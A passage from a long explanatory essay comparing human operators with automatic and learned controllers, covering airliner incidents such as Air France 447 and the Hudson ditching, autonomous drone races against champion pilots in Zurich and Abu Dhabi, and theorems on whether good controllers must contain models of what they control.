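Data can also become corrupted inside a computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The fault probably occurred while one flight-control computer was taking over from another, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

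Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Engineers usually protect against this by having several channels do the same calculation and outvote any that differs. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that a recent software version added a function without this cross-check, but calls any explanation a guess while the investigation continues.

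Visual Approach (2025), an aviation newsletter, found that solar activity was unusually low that day. This makes a solar storm less likely as the trigger, but cosmic rays from outside the solar system could still have corrupted a bit.

Regulators acted before they were certain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current version of the European order, explains that in the worst case, the fault could move the elevator more sharply than the aircraft's structure could withstand. The original order, issued in November 2025, affected around 6,000 aircraft, many of which were fixed by returning to the previous software, according to ch-aviation (2025). In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft needed the work, at three hours each.

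When a whole fleet runs the same software, a fault can affect every aircraft, but it can also be fixed quickly. Airlines corrected most of the 6,000 affected aircraft within days, far less time than they would have needed to retrain the pilots.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 2:10 a.m. UTC, the airspeed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. According to the official sequence quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law. In this mode the computers no longer prevented a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

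The designers had assumed that a crew without reliable airspeed could set a known pitch angle and thrust and keep flying. The aircraft was in level flight, so the pilots needed to do very little, but the one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

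According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then became misleading. Its designers had made the computers reject angle-of-attack readings at measured speeds below 60 knots, where an airliner should not be flying, so the warning stopped as the aircraft slowed further. It started again when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the correct response.

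The probes were a known weakness. Airbus and Air France had started replacing them two days before the crash, but the European regulator had decided not to require the change.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of handover 26 years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

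Bainbridge gave reasons to expect people to be bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. They cannot watch attentively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens, and their manual skills fade without use. Someone who has not been controlling a plant also needs time to work out its current state. Operators in process plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency they may have only seconds. They also need more skill than usual, because they tend to take over when something is already wrong.

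In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on operator training. Simulators can provide only part of that training, because people cannot simulate faults they have not foreseen.

Air France 447 fits much of this. The pilots had seconds to understand the situation, at night, with several messages and alarms to attend to at once. The investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Airliners cruise on autopilot, so ordinary flights had not given them that practice either.

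Bainbridge's argument fits the accident less well in other respects. She expected automation to leave people the hard cases, but this one was easy as long as the crew left the aircraft more or less alone. The investigators also examined more than a dozen earlier incidents in which the airspeed readings of similar aircraft failed in cruise. Those crews flew with much the same automation and presumably had as little practice, yet they kept control, so a lack of practice doesn't make a mistake inevitable, though it may make one more likely.

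Pilots with far less automation than the crew of Air France 447 have made a very similar error. In December 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off near New York without switching on the heaters for the airspeed probes. The probes iced over, the indicated speed rose, and the crew pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Bainbridge's argument therefore explains why the Air France crew were badly prepared, but it is not enough to explain why they pulled up.

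### When people made a new plan

Apollo 11's guidance computer had no information about the boulders in the lander's path, so Neil Armstrong had to steer past them while weighing the dangers of the surface against the remaining fuel.

Unneeded signals from a radar also unexpectedly overloaded the computer during that descent, and it raised a series of alarms. Its software restarted, dropped the less important jobs and continued guiding the lander. Ariane 5's units shut down in response to an error in a routine that no longer mattered. Both computers followed rules written in advance, so the outcomes differed because of what the engineers had prepared for.

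Preparation also helped the controllers on the ground decide quickly that the landing could continue. A few weeks earlier, they had mistakenly aborted a simulated landing because of a similar alarm, and had then worked out which alarms required an abort.

US Airways flight 1549 is a clearer case of a crew changing the goal. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The geese were heavier than the birds used in the engines' certification tests. The crew considered returning to LaGuardia or landing at Teterboro before Captain Chesley Sullenberger chose to land on the Hudson River. The aircraft came down on the water about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people aboard survived.

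The crew had time for only about a third of their checklist, which was written for a double engine failure at high altitude. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, long before the checklist called for it. The NTSB considered this critical because it kept the flight computers in their normal mode, with their protections working.

Those protections let Sullenberger pull the sidestick all the way back without stalling the aircraft. In the last seconds, they also weakened the effect of his pull, because the computers were damping the aircraft's motion at a high angle of attack. The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown mainly to the low speed of the approach. The aircraft came down at about 12.5 feet per second, while the calculations behind its certification for ditching had assumed 3.5. The computers were very useful once Sullenberger had decided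 where to go, but they could not have identified the river as a place to land.

The NTSB also had pilots try the alternatives in a simulator. Some reached a runway by turning back immediately. When one pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, the attempt failed. So a machine that could recognise the situation at once and choose among airports might, in principle, have saved the aircraft as well as the people.

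A good new plan can still fail for lack of options. In June 2026, both engines of a small jet stopped near Laredo, Texas. Kelety (2026) reports in *Both engines flamed out before small jet crashed in June on highway* that the pilots looked for a field or other flat ground, but controllers told them there was none nearby. The jet crashed on a highway, and one person died.

### Failing at a task, or meeting a different one

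People also fail in conditions they have trained for, even at ordinary tasks such as landing an aircraft. In May 2026, a United Airlines captain approached Newark in gusty wind after two changes of runway. The first officer told him twice that he was slow, adding the second time that he was also a little low. The captain felt that the aircraft was in a safe position to land, but it crossed a motorway at 19 feet and struck a light pole, according to NPR's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark* (2026).

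Ariane 5's software did what its specification required, but the specification assumed a different flight path. One way to distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to meet the specification is to ask whether the accident would still have happened if every part and person had worked as specified.

| Event | Assumption | What happened | Accident even if all worked as specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
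| Ariane 5 | The value would stay small, as on Ariane 4 | A faster trajectory made it too large | Yes |
| ispace, 2023 | A sudden jump in altitude means a failed sensor | The ground dropped away | Yes |
| ispace, 2025 | The rangefinder would deliver readings in time | They came too late | Probably not |
| Lion Air 610 | Pilots would quickly correct a false command | The commands kept returning and the crew did not understand them | Unclear |
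| JetBlue | The data used by the flight controls would be correct | Data probably became corrupted, and the nose pitched down | Probably not |
| Air France 447 | Pilots could fly without airspeed readings | The crew stalled the aircraft | No |

The Lion Air 610 crash is hard to classify because the sensor failed at its task, while MCAS responded as designed to the reading it received. Whether the pilots failed at their task depends on whether it was reasonable to specify that they would correct an unknown system within three seconds.

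Whether a machine failed also depends on how its task is defined. Ariane 5 failed at the task of putting its satellites into orbit, but the software never failed at the narrower task of running on Ariane 4's trajectory. Any machine can look infallible if its task is defined narrowly enough, while a pilot whose task is "flying safely" will be blamed for every crash. A fair comparison has to hold the machine and the pilot to the same description of the task.

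### What accident reports leave out

Investigators can reconstruct in great detail how a failure happened. After the Ariane 5 failure, for example, the inquiry board recovered both inertial reference units and read the error from their memory. But accident reports cannot show how often people or machines cope with the unexpected, because a flight that ends normally rarely leads to a report.

If automation fails 1,000 times and pilots take over each time but lose one aircraft, accident reports will describe the crew that failed and probably none of the 999 that coped. The successful rescues that people hear about are also unrepresentative. Flight 1549, for example, became famous because it was so unusual. Successes by machines are even easier to miss. Daniels worked on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of critical data, repaired corrupted ones and counted the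 repairs. He suspects that such corruption is quite common at cruising altitude, but does not know the numbers. The F-16's collision-avoidance system is an exception, because the Air Force counts the lives it saves.

The missing reports can themselves be dangerous. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash solved the problem, landed safely and left an incomplete record of what they had done. Many airlines now search flight-recorder data for trouble on flights that ended normally. These searches catch some of what accident reports miss, but the software mostly flags deviations that analysts have defined in advance.

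## Contests between people and learned controllers

Race organisers record every heat, so race results, unlike accident reports, include the runs that go well. People and machines also attempt the same task. Drone racing comes closest to a fair test because both can fly the same type of aircraft.

A racing drone is a small aircraft with four propellers. Its pilot steers it through a series of gates with two joysticks, wearing goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone. An autonomous drone flies through the same gates without a pilot. Its commands come from a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In the fastest drones, this rule is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers through *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer flies a simulated drone repeatedly, scores what happens with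 a numerical reward, and adjusts the numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

### Swift

In 2019, human pilots were still much faster than autonomous drones. The Micro Air Vehicle Laboratory (MAVLab) at Delft University of Technology won a million-dollar contest between autonomous drones that year. Its drone then raced the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher and completed the course in 11 seconds, while Kocher took six (Fortune, 2019).

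Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich developed Swift, a drone that beat three champions. The races took place in June 2022 on a purpose-built track in a hangar, according to the university's *Drone race*.

| Opponent | Record | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League champion, 2019 | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
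| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower.

Swift used a stereo camera, which can judge distance, and a motion sensor. One neural network found the gates in the images. Another set the total thrust and the rates of rotation 100 times a second. Pilots control the same quantities with joysticks. Swift responded to camera images within about 40 milliseconds, whereas expert pilots take about 220. Pilots on the ground also cannot feel the drone accelerate. However, their cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

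Swift benefited more from the hall than from any of this. The developers controlled the track, hardware and conditions. During test flights, they recorded the drone's exact position with external cameras, then used the recordings to correct their simulator and retrain the policy. The pilots had a week to practise. According to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, Swift flew worse when something as minor as the lighting changed.

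### Finding the gates with one camera

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held a contest that removed most of these advantages. The organisers supplied the drone, which weighed 966 grams and had a single camera and a motion sensor. They also chose the hall and the track, and banned external tracking. MAVLab won, and *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes its system in detail.

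MonoRace had a map of the track, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, which covers the paper's publication in *Science Robotics* in October 2026, reports that it flew without one. Its software works out the drone's position by comparing the gates in the image with their known locations. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by another competing group, confirms that the teams received track maps in advance. The teams were not allowed to measure the finished track precisely.

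The camera takes 90 images a second. For each image, the software predicts where the next gates should appear and crops the picture to that area. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. A separate program then draws lines along the marked edges and treats the points where the lines cross as the gate's corners, which works even when the marked shape is ragged. Every gate has an opening 1.5 metres wide, so the software can work out where the camera was from the positions of the corners in the image.

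Each position calculated this way is slightly wrong, and the software blends it with a running estimate from the motion sensor. It does this with a *Kalman filter*, which for a single coordinate works as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate, meaning its typical error squared, and R is the variance of the measurement. MAVLab set R for a position measurement at

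R = 0.02·d²/(N_c²·N_g)

where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c is the number of corners found and N_g is the number of gates they belong to. Four corners of one gate 5 metres away give a typical error of 18 centimetres. If the old estimate is good to 10 centimetres, K is 0.24, and the filter moves about a quarter of the way towards the measurement. Eight corners on two gates at that distance reduce the typical error to 6 centimetres, and the filter then moves 72 per cent of the way.

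Delay matters here too, because the drone travels almost half a metre in 17 milliseconds at its top speed of 28.2 metres per second, and the team assumed in simulation that each image arrived that late. The software therefore uses each image to correct its estimate of where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then recalculates the path since then from the motion data. This reduced the typical position error in simulation from 29 to 10 centimetres.

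The team also had to deal with sensor failures in the hardest turns, where vibration and thrust pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit and made its readings wildly wrong. These errors made one fast policy crash in two of four flights. The engineers then changed the software to compare each reading with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and to use the prediction whenever the two differed by more than 22 m/s². With this change, the policy completed its other three flights. A similar rule made ispace's Moon lander reject a correct altitude reading, but the rule worked in Abu Dhabi because the model was more reliable than the sensor in a sharp turn.

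Electrical interference from a cable problem corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone could complete both laps with half of its images corrupted. In the worst case, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

### A policy of ten thousand numbers

The position estimate goes to the policy. It has 24 inputs, which describe the drone's position and motion relative to the current gate and the location of the gate after that. Three layers of 64 units turn these inputs into four motor commands, 500 times a second. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds an offset, so the size of the policy follows from its layers:

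(24 × 64 + 64) + 2 × (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 4 + 4) = 10,180

At four bytes each, these numbers would take up about 40 kilobytes. Running the policy requires about five million multiplications a second, on a small processor that runs at 480 million cycles a second. The count leaves out the network that finds the gates, which runs on a separate computer. But the part that decides how to fly is tiny and still beat champions, so high performance at a bounded task evidently does not require a system large enough to do much else.

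Such networks originated in work on spacecraft landing. The Advanced Concepts Team at the European Space Agency (ESA) tried solving many optimisation problems in advance and training a network to reproduce the answers, rather than having a computer solve one during the flight. According to TU Delft, the networks could imitate the traditional algorithms with orders of magnitude less processing time.

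According to ESA (2025), the team wanted to test the idea on something cheaper than a spacecraft, so they used MAVLab's drones. Networks trained on optimal examples flew perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones. The engineers kept improving their model of the drone but could not get it to match the real one, so they switched to reinforcement learning.

In Demski's terms, MonoRace's selection happened during training, and the finished policy only steers. It is more like an elaborate cruise control than a rocket's solver, because it computes its commands directly without comparing possible flights.

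### Training on thousands of wrong drones

Since no model of the drone was exact, the team trained on many models with different errors. At the start of each simulated flight, the program randomly changed the drone's drag, thrust, motor response and other properties, by up to 40 or 50 per cent for most of the policies. The policy did not receive these values as input, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range. The real drone was then one more variation. This method is called *domain randomisation*.

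For most of the policies, the main reward at each step was the progress made towards the next gate:

(distance to the gate before the step) − (distance to the gate after it)

The policy earned one point for each metre of progress. It lost ten points for a crash, which also ended the flight and with it the chance to earn more. The team added penalties for flying through a gate off-centre, spinning fast and pointing the camera too far from the next gate. An early policy learned to switch the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power. This pattern is optimal for an idealised rocket landing, but it overheated the drone's motors, so the team added a penalty for abrupt commands.

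The simulated gates were also much narrower than the real ones. Most policies trained on openings of 40 to 50 centimetres, which left a margin for the drone's width and for errors in its position. The fastest policy trained mainly on openings of 55 centimetres, which let it cut corners more closely.

Guido de Croon, who supervised the team, told Live Science that training began with a network that could not fly and took millions of attempts. The simulator was very fast because it modelled only physics, without images.

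The engineers then tested each policy on 100 simulated flights with properties varied by up to 30 per cent. About 90 per cent of the flights succeeded, and the lap times closely matched those of the real drone. The simulated crash rates were less accurate, because many real crashes came from errors in the position estimate, which the simulator did not include.

During the fastest real flight, some of the measured forces fell outside the 30 per cent randomisation range, yet the drone remained stable. Randomisation had therefore considerably widened the range of conditions the drone could handle, but only for the properties the engineers had chosen to vary. Training varied the drone but kept the gates in the same positions on the Abu Dhabi course, so Popular Science's report that the team did not train the policy for one specific track is misleading.

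### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The races took place on 11 and 12 April 2025. Popular Science wrongly dates the win to November. The course had 11 gates, including one pair where the drone had to fly through the upper gate and then dive back through the lower one. Each run was two laps.

MAVLab brought several policies and named each after its best time. M23, which took about 23 seconds, was the most reliable and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development work or hardware. M16 was the fastest, at 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing, an average of roughly 70 kilometres per hour.

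The individual time trial best shows how much the software mattered, because all the teams flew the same drone. MAVLab won with a top speed of about 100 kilometres per hour on this course. Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* that the team from the South Korean institute KAIST came third with a top speed of 43 kilometres per hour. The KAIST drone followed a path calculated before the race, using model predictive control, the method that General Motors put into its engines. MAVLab's learned control probably accounts for much of the difference, but its drone also found its position differently and processed three times as many images per second.

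The best autonomous drones then raced the best pilots from a contest held in the same hall. These are the organisers' times, in seconds, for the heats that Bahnam and colleagues list:

| Heat | Winner | Time | Loser | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | MAVLab's drone | 17.18 | Vicent | None |
| Quarter-final | Killian | 24.07 | KAIST's drone | None |
| Quarter-final | Yuki | 23.06 | Fly for Future's drone | None |
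| Semi-final | Yuki | 20.74 | PlatonAir's drone | None |
| Semi-final | MAVLab's drone | 16.59 | Killian | None |
| Runner-up heat | PlatonAir's drone | 19.14 | Killian | 19.71 |
| Final | MAVLab's drone | None | Yuki | None |

MAVLab's semi-final was also its record run, and the 16.56 seconds come from the drone's own timing of the same flight.

None of the three champions recorded a time against MAVLab's drone, possibly because a pilot who sees a faster drone pulling away has to take risks. The best human time in the other heats, 19.71 seconds, is about three seconds slower than the drone's best. That is a large gap, but pilots racing slower opponents may have flown more cautiously.

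It is unclear how the judges decided the final. The organisers' results show a cross instead of a time for both sides. That is hard to reconcile with the account of Robin Ferede of the Delft team, whom ESA quotes as saying that "our drone crossed the finish line first". ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise in AI drone* reports only that the drone outpaced a pilot and won. All accounts agree that MAVLab officially won, but without times for the final, we can't tell how much faster the drone was.

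Half of the fourteen entries in these heats have no time, so just finishing was a big advantage. Even with M23's success rate, a drone would complete three heats in a row only about 69 per cent of the time. A failure rate of one in nine can be acceptable in a race if it allows the drone to fly faster, though it would be unacceptable in an airliner's automatic landing system.

The drone finished third in a race between four autonomous drones. It started first and flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drone, so it soon had to overtake the others. But its policy had inputs only for its own motion and the gates, so it could not detect the other drones and flew into one. Head-to-head heats against a slower pilot had hardly exposed this weakness.

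### The rematch

The second season, by contrast, ended with a human win. On 21 and 22 January 2026, a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest lap of the event at 12.03 seconds, ahead of MAVLab at 12.83. It then lost a best-of-nine series to the human world champion MinChan Kim by five heats to four, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release for the organisers. In the last heat, the drone hit a gate and could not continue.

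*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in the early heats Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the decider he pushed harder from the start, while staying far enough behind to avoid the turbulence from its propellers. Kim was adapting to his opponent, which a policy like MonoRace's cannot do because it has no information about an opponent. It is not public whether TII's drone had any.

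Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, told Dajani that the decisive difference was recovery. Kim fell and flew on, but the autonomous drone could not recover from a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting can disturb the drone's camera and air from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors. Swift also could not recover from a crash, because its developers had not trained it to continue after one.

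Neither result settles who is better. A drone that wins 60 per cent of its heats, as Swift did, would still lose a best-of-nine series 27 per cent of the time. *On Your Own* (2026), a paper from the same institute, claims only that its system can match professional pilots, whether or not the hall has external tracking. That seems a fair description of the sport today, since the machines are faster on a clean run but the best pilots are more likely to finish.

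MAVLab won the 2026 race between several autonomous drones, after crashing in the same type of race the year before. It had evidently fixed the problem, but the standard of racing was still low. In the four-drone race that Dajani watched, two drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

### Racing cars and fighter aircraft

Gran Turismo Sophy, a policy that Sony's AI division trained for a realistic car-racing video game, makes the role of reaction speed easier to examine. In July 2021, it set faster laps than leading human players but lost the team race by 86 points to 70. Its developers improved it, and in October a team of four Sophy cars won by 104 to 52.

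Sophy received a precise map of the track edges and the exact position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars, while the drivers had to judge all of this from a screen. Sophy changed its commands only ten times a second, but it could respond within about 30 milliseconds. To test how much this response speed mattered, its developers retrained it with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds for time trials on one course. All three versions still beat the best human lap. Sophy's lead on a known, empty course therefore did not depend on fast reactions. Its precise information and enormous amount of practice are likelier explanations.

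Delay may still matter for drones despite the experiment's result. A car on a track is fairly stable, and a learned policy can anticipate the bends because they never move. A racing drone at 28 metres per second travels more than 5 metres during a human delay of 0.2 seconds, and it has to cope with unpredictable disturbances.

In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program received exact data on its opponent's position and movement at all times, while the pilot had to find the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. The program also tended to make head-on gun attacks at close range, which air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision. The pilot had spent a career following those rules, but breaking them in the simulator had no real consequences.

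Tests with real aircraft allowed a fairer comparison, but the result was less clear. In September 2023, a modified F-16 called the X-62A flew under AI control in dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to intervene. US officials did not disclose who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the X-62A's flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

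Robots have had less success in sports that require a more humanlike body. Popular Science reports that the fastest robot sprinters are quick over short bursts but tend to run into walls or catch fire.

### What the two sides do not share

A single camera and a motion sensor only roughly mirror what a human pilot perceives, although the organisers in Abu Dhabi described them that way. The motion sensor measures the autonomous drone's acceleration, which a pilot has to infer from the picture. But the human pilot also gets help from a narrow optimising system, an automatic controller on board the drone. The pilot's joysticks set how fast the drone should rotate, and the controller's fast feedback loop drives the motors to achieve that rate. MonoRace's policy replaces this loop and commands the motors directly.

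Practice is harder to equalise. Swift's policy trained on about a hundred million simulated steps in less than an hour. At 100 commands a second, that equals more than 11 days of continuous flying, all on the track where it would race. The pilots had a week on that track but many years of racing on others. Swift therefore practised on the course for far more hours than the pilots, but learned it in much less calendar time. Contests compare the resulting skill but give no common measure of the effort behind it.

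Fatigue hardly matters, because a run lasts less than half a minute. This probably favours people, since one of an autopilot's main advantages is that it stays steady for many hours. Nerves do matter, though. Kim told Dajani that he could hardly breathe while flying.

The largest inequality is in who makes the changes between heats. MAVLab flew policy M17 in its quarter-final and M16, a retrained version of M17, in its semi-final. When a crash knocked the camera out of alignment, the engineers flew a slower policy around the course, and a program then searched for the camera angle that best matched the recorded images to the map. The engineers also chose which policy to risk against each opponent. A human pilot makes comparable adjustments alone, often during the flight.

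Each heat matched one person against a policy of ten thousand numbers developed by MAVLab's nine-member team. The policy learned to fly from scratch, so the team also had to adapt the idea of a guidance network from spacecraft to drones. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their gate detection relies heavily on rectangular gates, whereas people can fly through gates of other shapes without any training. If the organisers had used round gates, the engineers would have had to change the detection system first.

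## What theorems say a controller must know

A policy of about ten thousand numbers beat champion drone pilots on one course. Winning a race cannot show whether a controller must contain a description of the thing it controls, or how much more it would need to contain to do other jobs. Several theorems address these questions, but they tend to be weaker than their titles suggest.

### Every good regulator

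The boldest claim is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is a controller that keeps something steady. Conant and Ashby concluded that a regulator has to model the system it controls, which engineers had treated as one option among many. They extended the conclusion to the brain, which in their view must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

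Their proof concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator counts as good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy:

H = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, H is zero.

Suppose a room ends up at 20 degrees if the regulator heats it on cold days and cools it on hot ones. The outcome is then always the same, so its entropy is zero. If two heaters work equally well, the regulator could choose between them by tossing a coin and still be perfect. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. Each of the best regulators that remain gives one fixed response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

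So the proof covers only regulators that are both as successful and as simple as possible, as *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises a more damaging objection: the mapping may assign the same response to every state. In a room that stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather, a heater that never comes on would count as a model of the weather. Even the useful mapping, from cold to heating and from hot to cooling, cannot predict what would happen if the heater stayed off. And since entropy measures only predictability, a regulator that held the room at 5 degrees would count as just as good as one that held it at 20.

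### A repaired theorem

Virgo and colleagues keep the idea but change what "model" means. Consider a thermostat with two states, on and off, that raises or lowers the temperature of a room by one degree at each step. Its sensor signals only when the room reaches 21 degrees or 19:

| Heater | Room now | Room next | Signal | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19° | 20° | None | On |
| On | 20° | 21° | High | Off |
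| Off | 21° | 20° | None | Off |
| Off | 20° | 19° | Low | On |

Each of these four combinations leads to another of the four, so the room always stays between 19 and 21 degrees. An observer can read the table as a list of beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If the heater is on and the high signal arrives, the room must be at 21 degrees, which fits the belief the thermostat holds when the heater is off. If no signal arrives, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20 degrees. The thermostat retains only "19 or 20", but the definition allows a system to forget.

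Virgo and colleagues prove that if a controller can keep a system within acceptable limits from at least one starting point, an observer can attribute beliefs to the controller that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof needs no assumption about simplicity, but the attributed model depends partly on the observer, who chooses what to count as the goal and may find several interpretations that fit.

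The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its one "belief", that the door is somewhere acceptable, never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and the model reflects real knowledge of the case. The theorem covers both, so it cannot show that good control requires intelligence. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer must always start by building a model.

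### The internal model principle

In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a stricter result in control engineering, the *internal model principle*. As Ruffini (2025) summarises it in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances completely only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

The simplest disturbance is a constant one, such as a steady slope. A constant d obeys the equation

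ḋ = 0

The second term of the cruise-control rule adds up past error. If w is the running total and e the error, then ẇ = e, and once the error is zero this becomes

ẇ = 0

which is the same equation. The integrator can therefore hold whatever constant value cancels the slope, with no error left to sustain it.

This copy works only for constants. An example is a car without air resistance whose controller has gains of 0.5 for the present error and 0.1 for the accumulated error. If the road gets steadily steeper, so that the pull of gravity along it grows by 0.01 m/s² every second, the throttle command has to grow just as fast, which requires a permanent speed error of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 m/s. On rolling hills with a crest every 30 seconds and grades of up to 2 per cent, the speed swings by about 0.35 m/s either way. A second integrator would remove the error on the steepening road. An oscillator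 with a period of 30 seconds would remove the error on the hills, but not if the crests came every 20 seconds.

The integrator models the disturbance rather than the car, and in very little detail, since it works equally well against a slope, a headwind or a trailer. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that Wonham called the environment in such problems a "convenient fiction". They show that this type of internal model corresponds to a very limited reasoner, which changes its beliefs over time but makes no real use of what it observes.

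The principle applies only to controllers that must keep working when conditions change. A driver who knew the slope exactly could cancel it with a fixed amount of extra throttle and no integrator, but only while the slope and the car stayed as assumed. According to Ruffini, the classical version also covers only linear systems, and nothing equally strong holds for non-linear ones without further assumptions.

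### Agents with many goals

A regulator has one goal. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ask what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many. Their answer is a *world model*, a representation from which the results of possible actions can be predicted. The term has become loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean something exact, an estimate of the probability

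P(s′ | s, a)

that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

The world in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. There is no built-in reward. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions according to that goal and what has happened so far.

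The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next time step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the *depth*. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order.

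The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best possible strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it chooses can then work out every transition probability P, with an error of at most

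√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How choices give away probabilities

The idea of the proof is to offer the agent a bet. Imagine a door that sticks and opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent can press a left-hand button and then try the door ten times, succeeding if it opens at most k times. Or it can press a right-hand button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. Which button is better depends on k:

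| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent changes buttons at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3 (three openings in ten tries) for the probability that the door opens. The agent can choose well only if its choices depend on that probability, so its policy must contain the information. The method does not require access to the agent's inner workings.

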